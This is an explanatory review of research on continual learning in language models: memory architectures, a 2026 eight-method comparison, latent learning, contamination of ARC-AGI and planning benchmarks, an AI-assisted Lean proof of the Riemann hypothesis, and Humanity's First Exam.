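A system that keeps its updates has to decide what to train on and where in the network to store what it learns. SEAL, a 2025 method from researchers at MIT, has the model write its own training material. Given a passage, for example, the model writes out some of its implications and is then trained on them. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for material that improves the updated model's answers. This resembles the proposal to reward a model for notes that help later copies, except that the notes go into the weights. In another test, on simplified ARC puzzles, the model chose its own data transformations and training settings. But SEAL didn't prevent forgetting, and performance on earlier material declined as updates accumulated.

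Titans, from Google researchers, is an intermediate case between working memory and lasting learning. Alongside attention, it has a small memory network M that keeps training while the model reads. For each token, the model computes a key k and a value v, and M learns to produce the value when given the key. Leaving out a momentum term, the update is

M ← (1 − α)M − η∇‖M(k) − v‖²

where M on the left and in the first term on the right stands for the memory's weights, α controls how fast it forgets and η how fast it learns. An unexpected token produces a large error and so a large change. The rest of the network stays fixed. The memory is made of weights, but it serves the text at hand, so it is closer to a very long working memory than to experience that the model takes into its next job.

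Nested Learning, a later Google proposal, extends this to a whole range of speeds. Behrouz and colleagues place an ordinary transformer's two memories at the extremes, since attention adapts to every new token and the trained weights stay fixed. The Hope model adds blocks in between. Block ℓ collects the errors on the tokens it sees and updates its weights only once every C_ℓ tokens:

θ_ℓ ← θ_ℓ − (sum of the scaled errors over the last C_ℓ tokens)

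Suppose three blocks update every 10, 100 and 1,000 tokens. If new material overwrites something in the first block, a slower one may still have it. But all three update together at token 1,000, and Behrouz and colleagues say that forgetting can still happen when updates coincide. The model also has to fit everything it learns into a fixed number of weights.

*Language Models Need Sleep* tries to solve both problems by giving the model periods of sleep, when it takes in little or no new information. In the first stage, the model activates new weights in a slower block and trains the enlarged model to reproduce what the smaller version had learned, including what the faster blocks had recently picked up. The smaller version generates text and hides part of it, and the larger one earns a reward for continuing the visible part in a similar way. The older weights stay stable while the new ones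 learn. In the second stage, called dreaming, the model generates its own practice material, emphasising what it has recently learned, and trains on it with reinforcement learning. It also combines parts of the network that specialise in unrelated subjects, to try to find connections between them.

Behrouz and colleagues tested the model on recall of new facts, long contexts and few-shot learning, in which the model must learn a task from a handful of examples. They report that the results support the use of sleep. Few-shot learning is closer to transfer than recalling stored facts is, though an improvement could come from extra practice in general rather than from anything the model learned on an earlier task. A design that activates new weights at each sleep must also eventually retire old ones to meet the fixed storage limits in Meinert and colleagues' standard for continual learning.

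### Eight methods under one protocol

Researchers usually test notes and weight updates in different ways, which makes them hard to compare. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), published in July, puts eight methods through the same procedure. A model goes through a series of stages, learns from each by one method, and takes a test on every stage after each update. If R_{i,j} is its score on stage j after learning from stage i, and R_{0,j} its score before any learning, then forward transfer over K stages is

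FWT = [1/(K − 1)] × Σ_{k=2}^{K} (R_{k−1,k} − R_{0,k})

Forward transfer is the average gain on a stage the model has not yet learned from. If the model scored 40% on biology at the start and 46% after learning only about finance, its forward transfer to biology would be six points. Backward transfer is the final score on each earlier stage minus the score just after the model learned it, so a negative value indicates forgetting.

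All eight methods used Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode off. They fall into four families:

- GEPA and ACE change only the prompt. GEPA repeatedly rewrites the instructions and keeps the best version, while ACE maintains a playbook.
- SFT is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. SDFT is similar but also pulls the model towards the answers its previous version would have given.
- GRPO and SDPO use reinforcement learning on the model's own answers. GRPO rewards the correct ones, and SDPO trains on preferences between pairs.
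- Cartridges and In-place TTT compress material into a small add-on or a temporary weight update.

In the first test, the model learned to use software tools, then to answer questions about finance, then biology, with 500 examples of each. GEPA's finance score rose by almost 40 points, then lost nearly all of that gain when the method moved on to biology. So a method that keeps rewriting the prompt can forget even when the weights are frozen. The compression methods learned little, and only SDFT finished with all three scores at or above where they started.

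This is a real advantage of training the weights, but the test required each method to carry a single prompt or playbook forward. A developer could avoid much of the prompt's forgetting by saving a separate prompt for each subject and loading the right one. The three subjects were also chosen to have little in common, so the test mainly measures retention and offers little opportunity for transfer.

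For the second test, the researchers compared four versions of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026 and tested the model on facts that had changed and facts that had stayed the same. They scored answers by F1, which measures overlap with the right answer on a scale from 0 to 1. GEPA did best on changed facts, reaching 0.24, but its score on stable facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. SDFT's score on stable facts fell further, from about 0.30 to 0.15, apparently because the pull towards the model's old answers interfered with learning the new ones and corrupted others. Among the methods that trained the weights, only GRPO avoided improving on one kind of fact while getting worse on the other, and its average gain was a modest 1.6 points.

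None of the eight methods looks up facts in a searchable store. For facts that change, such as an address or an officeholder, a file of dated entries would probably work better than any of them, because replacing one entry doesn't change the others.

The third test is the most relevant to transfer. The model read companies' annual reports, one year at a time from 2015 to 2020, and predicted whether each company's shares would rise or fall over the next 30 days. Its accuracy began at about 50%, no better than chance. With SDFT, accuracy on years the model hadn't yet learned from rose to about 62%, while with the prompt methods and GRPO it fell. GEPA had added general advice on financial analysis to its prompt, which didn't help the model predict.

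The researchers conclude that SDFT accumulated weak signals that lasted from year to year. But a lasting pattern should also improve accuracy on past years, and that stayed at about 50%. The later figures for future accuracy also cover fewer years, so one unusual year could have a large effect. The result suggests, but is far from proving, that training stored something general in the weights that a prompt couldn't hold.

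The last test used chains of tasks in an email program, such as creating a label, renaming it and then applying it to a message. Each step depends on what the agent did before.

| What changed | Methods that changed only the prompt | Methods that trained the weights |
|---|---|---|
| The subject | Learned quickly, then lost much of it | SDFT kept all three subjects at or above their starting scores |
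| Particular facts | Largest gains on new facts, with losses on stable ones | GRPO made modest gains without that trade-off; SDFT damaged stable facts |
| The stock market | Worse on future years | SDFT improved on future years; GRPO got worse and SFT stayed near chance |
| The state of an email program | ACE raised success on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5% | SFT raised it from 0% to 40.0% |

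The last row shows that learning in notes and learning in weights can both help, but it isn't a fair comparison of the two. ACE ran on a model with 32 billion weights and SFT on one with 8 billion, and the smaller model learned from the successes of a stronger agent rather than from its own experience. Success declined in every case as the chains got longer, and the fine-tuned model completed only 6.7% of ten-step chains.

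*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* concludes that prompts alone are insufficient for most kinds of change. For a small model with its reasoning switched off, this conclusion seems fair for new subjects and perhaps for slow trends. It is less convincing for new facts, where a prompt got the best score, and for the email tasks, where a playbook helped at every length. A stronger model may write better notes and ignore them when it should, so the results are weak evidence about whether the models of late 2026 need new weights for the same changes.

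### Facts a model has learned but can't use

Putting experience into the weights can also make it less flexible. *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) starts from an old psychology experiment. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty explored a maze and passed food and water without taking any. When the researchers later put them back hungry or thirsty, the rats went straight to what they needed, so they had learned where the food and water were before that was of any use to them.

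Neural networks are often bad at this. A model trained on "Plato taught Aristotle" can learn to answer "Who did Plato teach?" but may fail on "Who taught Aristotle?" It can easily answer the second question if the original sentence is in its context window. Training strengthened the computation that leads from Plato to Aristotle, but nothing in training required the reverse. Noroozizadeh and colleagues' transformer, which learned a graph so well, was trained on every edge in both directions.

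Lampinen and colleagues built a cleaner test with codebooks, each of which matches 40 input symbols to output symbols, like a simple cipher. They trained a transformer from scratch on the full definition of every codebook and on examples of encoded messages. For some codebooks, certain symbols never appeared in the example messages. After training, the model could recite the definitions, including those symbols, and could encode the symbols correctly when the definition was in its context. Without the definition in context, its accuracy on them was close to zero.

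The researchers then put the relevant training document back into the context window, usually along with some irrelevant ones. The model now did very well on the codebooks and on a similar test of reversed facts. Adding only irrelevant documents or training on more text at once made little difference, so the gain came from the content of the relevant document.

A weaker version of the effect appeared in mazes, where an agent had often passed certain objects but never had to go to one. Retrieving an earlier journey through the same maze helped the agent reach these objects, though it still did far worse than with familiar targets. Reaching a new goal takes many correct moves, so remembering where the object is solves only part of the problem.

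A model can sometimes pass such tests using only its weights. On a set of facts about categories, the model could often infer a fact it hadn't been told from facts about similar things. For instance, if most birds in the training data have wings, it can guess that an eagle does. When the researchers removed most of these clues, performance fell, and retrieval had a clearer advantage.

One remedy is to write out a fact's implications and train the model on those too, as SEAL does. But then someone, or the model, has to guess which implications will matter. Keeping a record of the original experience postpones that decision, as the complete log did for the agents playing ARC-AGI-3.

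In these experiments the researchers supplied the right document, but a deployed system would have to find it, perhaps without any indication that it is needed. The model must also have learned how to use what it retrieves. When the researchers left out training examples in which one part of a document helps with another, accuracy on the hardest questions was only about 12% for reversed facts and 6% for codebooks, even with the right document in view. Lampinen and colleagues therefore see the two kinds of memory as complementary, because training teaches the network how to use a record, which then supplies details that training didn't store in a usable form.

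## Whether the test problems are new to the models

Lampinen and colleagues trained their network from scratch, so they knew which symbols it had never had to encode. Researchers who test a commercial model don't know this about it. A high score on a supposedly unfamiliar problem is evidence of transfer only if neither the model nor its harness (the software it runs inside) was prepared for that problem. Even without cheating, the model may have encountered the question on the web or been trained on thousands like it, or the engineers who built its harness may have already worked out part of the answer.

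### Secret questions in a familiar format

The usual protection is to keep some questions secret. Chollet and colleagues describe three main sets of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

| Set | Puzzles | Who could have seen them | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public training | 400 | Anyone | Practice |
| Semi-private | 120 | Companies whose models receive them through an API | Intermediate scores |
| Private | 120 | In theory, nobody outside ARC Prize | Final competition scores |

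Testing a commercial model on the private puzzles would mean sending them to the company's servers, and then they would no longer be private. ARC Prize therefore scores these models on the semi-private set, which carries some risk of leaks.

Keeping the test puzzles secret doesn't prevent a model from being trained on similar ones. If the public and hidden puzzles are independent samples from the same distribution, the gap Δ that Zhao and colleagues measure is zero, even if ARC Prize keeps the hidden ones secret. For a model trained on enough public puzzles, the hidden ones are then new questions of a familiar kind, as in the older language tests. Chollet and colleagues think this is happening with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, though they can't tell whether developers intend it.

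Their evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC Prize's software gives a model each grid as rows of digits, without any reference to ARC or colours. Yet the model's reasoning included "Target is Green (3)" and later called 6 magenta. ARC uses those colours for 3 and 6, and nothing in the digits suggests them, so the model had almost certainly learned ARC's colour code in training and recognised the format from the grids alone.

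This doesn't show that the model had seen the puzzle or knew its rule, and Chollet and colleagues can't say how much the familiarity helped. It probably helps somewhat. Nguyen and Trinh's small model benefited from practice on real ARC puzzles but not from practice on artificial ones, so the real puzzles apparently share a style that is useful to learn.

Engineers can also build the preparation into the harness. This probably explains why Claude Opus 4.6, with a hand-tuned harness, scored 97.1% on one ARC-AGI-3 game and 0% on another. The second game may have been harder, but the model's official average was below 1%, so most of the 97.1% must have come from what people had built into the harness. Chollet's rule against custom-made harnesses addresses this kind of preparation, but not practice already in the weights.

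### The same puzzle in different words

Another way to test for familiarity is to disguise a known problem. In 2023 Valmeekam, Kambhampati and colleagues did this in PlanBench, a set of planning tests. One domain is Blocksworld, in which a hand moves one block at a time until the stacks match a target. In the disguised version, "attack" means pick up a block and "overcome" means stack it on another. To put block A on block B, the model has to attack A, then overcome A from B. The prompt explains all the rules in the new vocabulary, so a program that searches for a plan can solve both versions equally easily.

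GPT-4 solved about a third of the ordinary problems and almost none of those disguised by changing the words. In 2024, OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, solved nearly all the ordinary problems and about half of the disguised ones. Training a model to reason at length seems to have made it less dependent on familiar words.

A lower score on the disguised version shows that a model relied on the words, but it doesn't show that the model can't plan. A person would probably also make more mistakes if "attack" meant "pick up". These results are now old. Even a perfect score from a model of late 2026 would be hard to interpret, because this disguise has been public for years. A fairer test would use newly invented words each time.

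In *Means-Ends Analysis Helps LLMs Plan in Continuous-State Domains*, Li and Kingsford (2026) instead built a new kind of planning problem about mixing liquids. In one example, three vessels each hold 10 litres of a different liquid, and the goal is 5 litres containing 40% of the first, 40% of the second and 20% of the third. The plan is to pour 2, 2 and 1 litres into an empty vessel. Because a model can pour any amount, it can't list all the possible moves and has to calculate how much to pour.

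With its reasoning mode off and an ordinary chain of thought, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 95.1% of the problems that reduce to a set of linear equations. When the liquids had to pass through an intermediate vessel, it solved 33.3%. GPT-5.4 fell similarly, from 91.9% to 28.9%. But these problems are harder as well as less familiar. The amount of a liquid that reaches the target is

volume poured from the intermediate vessel × concentration of the liquid in that vessel

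and the plan has to choose both, so the equations are no longer linear. The fall in scores is therefore a poor measure of how much unfamiliarity hurts.

Li and Kingsford then prompted the models to compare the current state with the goal, divide the difference into subgoals, calculate each amount before pouring, and list the contents of every vessel after each step. On the harder problems, Sonnet's score rose to 87.4%, while GPT-5.4's rose only to 46.5%. Across all the problems, Sonnet's score rose from 77.8% to 94.5%. It still reached 91.0% without the instructions on subgoals and 90.5% without those on tracking the vessels, so help with either planning or working memory provided most of the gain.

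Sonnet could evidently carry out a method that it didn't usually use unprompted. This is less serious than being unable to plan, but it matters for unfamiliar problems, where perhaps nobody knows which method to suggest. Sonnet might also have found the method with its reasoning mode on, but the experiment didn't test this.

### Problems with no known answer

An unsolved mathematical problem is new in a way that few benchmark questions are, because a model can't have learned an answer that nobody had. AI has helped to solve hundreds of long-standing problems since September, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*. The most famous is the Riemann hypothesis of 1859, which concerns how evenly the prime numbers are distributed. If ψ(X) is the sum of log p over all powers of primes p up to X, the hypothesis is equivalent to

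|ψ(X) − X| ≤ C√X (log X)²

for some constant C and every X from 2 upwards. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof that he had found with Claude. It is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

This is stronger evidence than most successes because people had named the problem in advance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky on this point. After earlier results, one could suspect that AI was solving whichever famous problems happened to suit it. The Riemann hypothesis was the problem people had most often named as a warning sign, and a week before the announcement forecasters still did not expect a proof until 2035.

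Although the answer was new, Claude's training presumably included much of the work that mathematicians had done on the problem and related ones, and it didn't have to discover the rules of proof. The proof may therefore be a new combination of known parts. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, told Hindustan Times that an AI proof of a weaker result from October, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, used many ideas that people had toyed with but never put together. But his first impression of the Riemann proof was that it was completely different.

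Nobody can yet say whether the proof contains a new kind of mathematics. No person has read all 17 million lines, and McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that the leading mathematician Terence Tao had said in March that a proof would need either a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between separate fields. Even if the proof only recombines existing ideas, that is far more impressive than applying the same shift to a string of letters twice, which the small models of 2025 failed to do.

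In January, Chollet and colleagues argued that AI reasoning is reliable where a model's training covers the subject well and its answers can be checked. Mathematics meets both conditions, so the proof fits their account. Understanding AI similarly suggests that the ability may not extend far beyond mathematics and programming. The ARC-AGI-3 games are better evidence of whether it does, since the player has to discover the rules, although developers may have trained later models on similar games.

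### What went into the Riemann proof

The proof builds on an argument that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969 for a similar problem in a simpler setting. To count a set of N points, the argument constructs a polynomial that is zero at all of them, with each zero repeated m times. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, including repeats, so

N ≤ D/m

and more repeats give a tighter limit. Mathematicians handle the repeats by differentiating, which doesn't work for whole numbers.

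According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge found a substitute, a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. In the note Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge says he steered the work to the right setting before Claude "far outpaced" him. Claude suggested a chain of length √X for a sum over the primes up to X, and Alpöge says it made tens of similarly surprising contributions. He isn't yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and his account of them relies on a machine-written summary.

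Human guidance was therefore important, at least early on. Alpöge has a doctorate in mathematics from Princeton and had wanted to prove the Riemann hypothesis since college. The mathematician Steven Strogatz called Alpöge and the model "a very skilled AI jockey riding a very fast AI horse", as The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* reports. It is hard to tell how far the model would have got alone, or with a less skilled user.

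Lean's contribution is easier to estimate. Suppose that a model wrote 17 million lines with an independent chance of one in a million of an error in each. The probability of a perfect file would be

(1 − 10⁻⁶)^17,000,000 ≈ e⁻¹⁷

or about one in 24 million. Without a checker, LeCun's argument about compounding errors would apply with full force. Lean rejects an invalid step, so the model can try again.

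Much less is known about memory. Even at one token per line, the proof would fill a million-token context window 17 times, so the system must have stored most of it elsewhere. Lean files are a particularly good external memory because once Lean has accepted a theorem, later steps can rely on its statement without rereading its proof. Ordinary notes files have no similar check for mistakes. It is unclear how Claude kept track of ideas that weren't yet formal, how many copies of it worked on the problem, and how much computing power they used. Anthropic declined to comment for Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*.

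The proof is strong evidence of what a person, a model and a checker can do together, but it can't isolate the effects of planning, working memory or continual learning. Isolating them would require repeated attempts at comparable problems, removing the guidance, the stored results and the checker one at a time. Lencevicius could do this with games because each run required few resources and was scored numerically.

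### Easy questions asked more than once

Four days after Alpöge's announcement, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) reported how models do on questions that most people find easy. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The exam has 544 questions, in groups of four closely related ones.

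The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be consistently right across repeated attempts and related questions, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. When one success in four attempts was enough, they all scored 100%, so they could do the tasks, but not every time.

A fall of this size could happen even if small changes in wording don't confuse the models. A model with an independent 97% chance of getting each answer right gets four in a row right about 89% of the time. Kelly and colleagues also kept a starting question only if at least one of five models from the spring got it wrong at least once in four attempts, so the models are probably more reliable on everyday questions. The best models may also have improved since then, and Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant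 progress over the previous six months.

The exam provides little evidence about planning or continual learning. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. A better plan won't help a model that misreads the colour of a letter. The questions were newly written but don't require discovering new rules, so the mistakes are poor evidence that models can't handle unfamiliar problems.

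They do show why success on a very hard problem can coexist with mistakes on easy ones. With a reliable checker, a system that has probability p of success on each attempt needs to succeed only once in N attempts. If the attempts are independent, the probability of this is

1 − (1 − p)^N

which is over 99% for p = 0.001 and N = 5,000. Without a checker, a system that has to be right k times in a row succeeds with probability p^k, and even p = 0.97 gives only about 5% for k = 100. Mathematicians working with Lean are in the first situation. Someone who relies on a model to read a hundred photographs is often in the second.

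### What the games leave out

In 2024 Chollet said that artificial general intelligence would have arrived when people could no longer create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. Humanity's First Exam contains some tasks that may qualify, but model scores of 96% to 98% suggest that such tasks are getting harder to find.

The near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3 don't settle the matter, and ARC Prize says that GPT-6 Astra's result is not proof of artificial general intelligence. The games are deterministic and have a narrow format and fixed mechanics and goals, which makes learning much easier. If a key always does the same thing in the same situation, a player can often learn its effect from one press. If one key instead worked 80% of the time and another 60%, there would be more than a one-in-five chance that the worse key did at least as well as the better one over ten presses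 of each. A player would need to keep counts over many trials and avoid drawing conclusions too early, which the early models were bad at even in deterministic games.

For the next benchmark in the series, which would be ARC-AGI-4, ARC Prize is considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system helps improve itself or its successors. A test of self-improvement could measure continual learning more directly than the present games do, because in those games what a player learns in one doesn't have to help it in the next. Innovation will be harder to score than a game, whose designers know what counts as winning. No one can write an answer key for an idea that nobody has had yet, and outside mathematics there is seldom an automatic checker like Lean.
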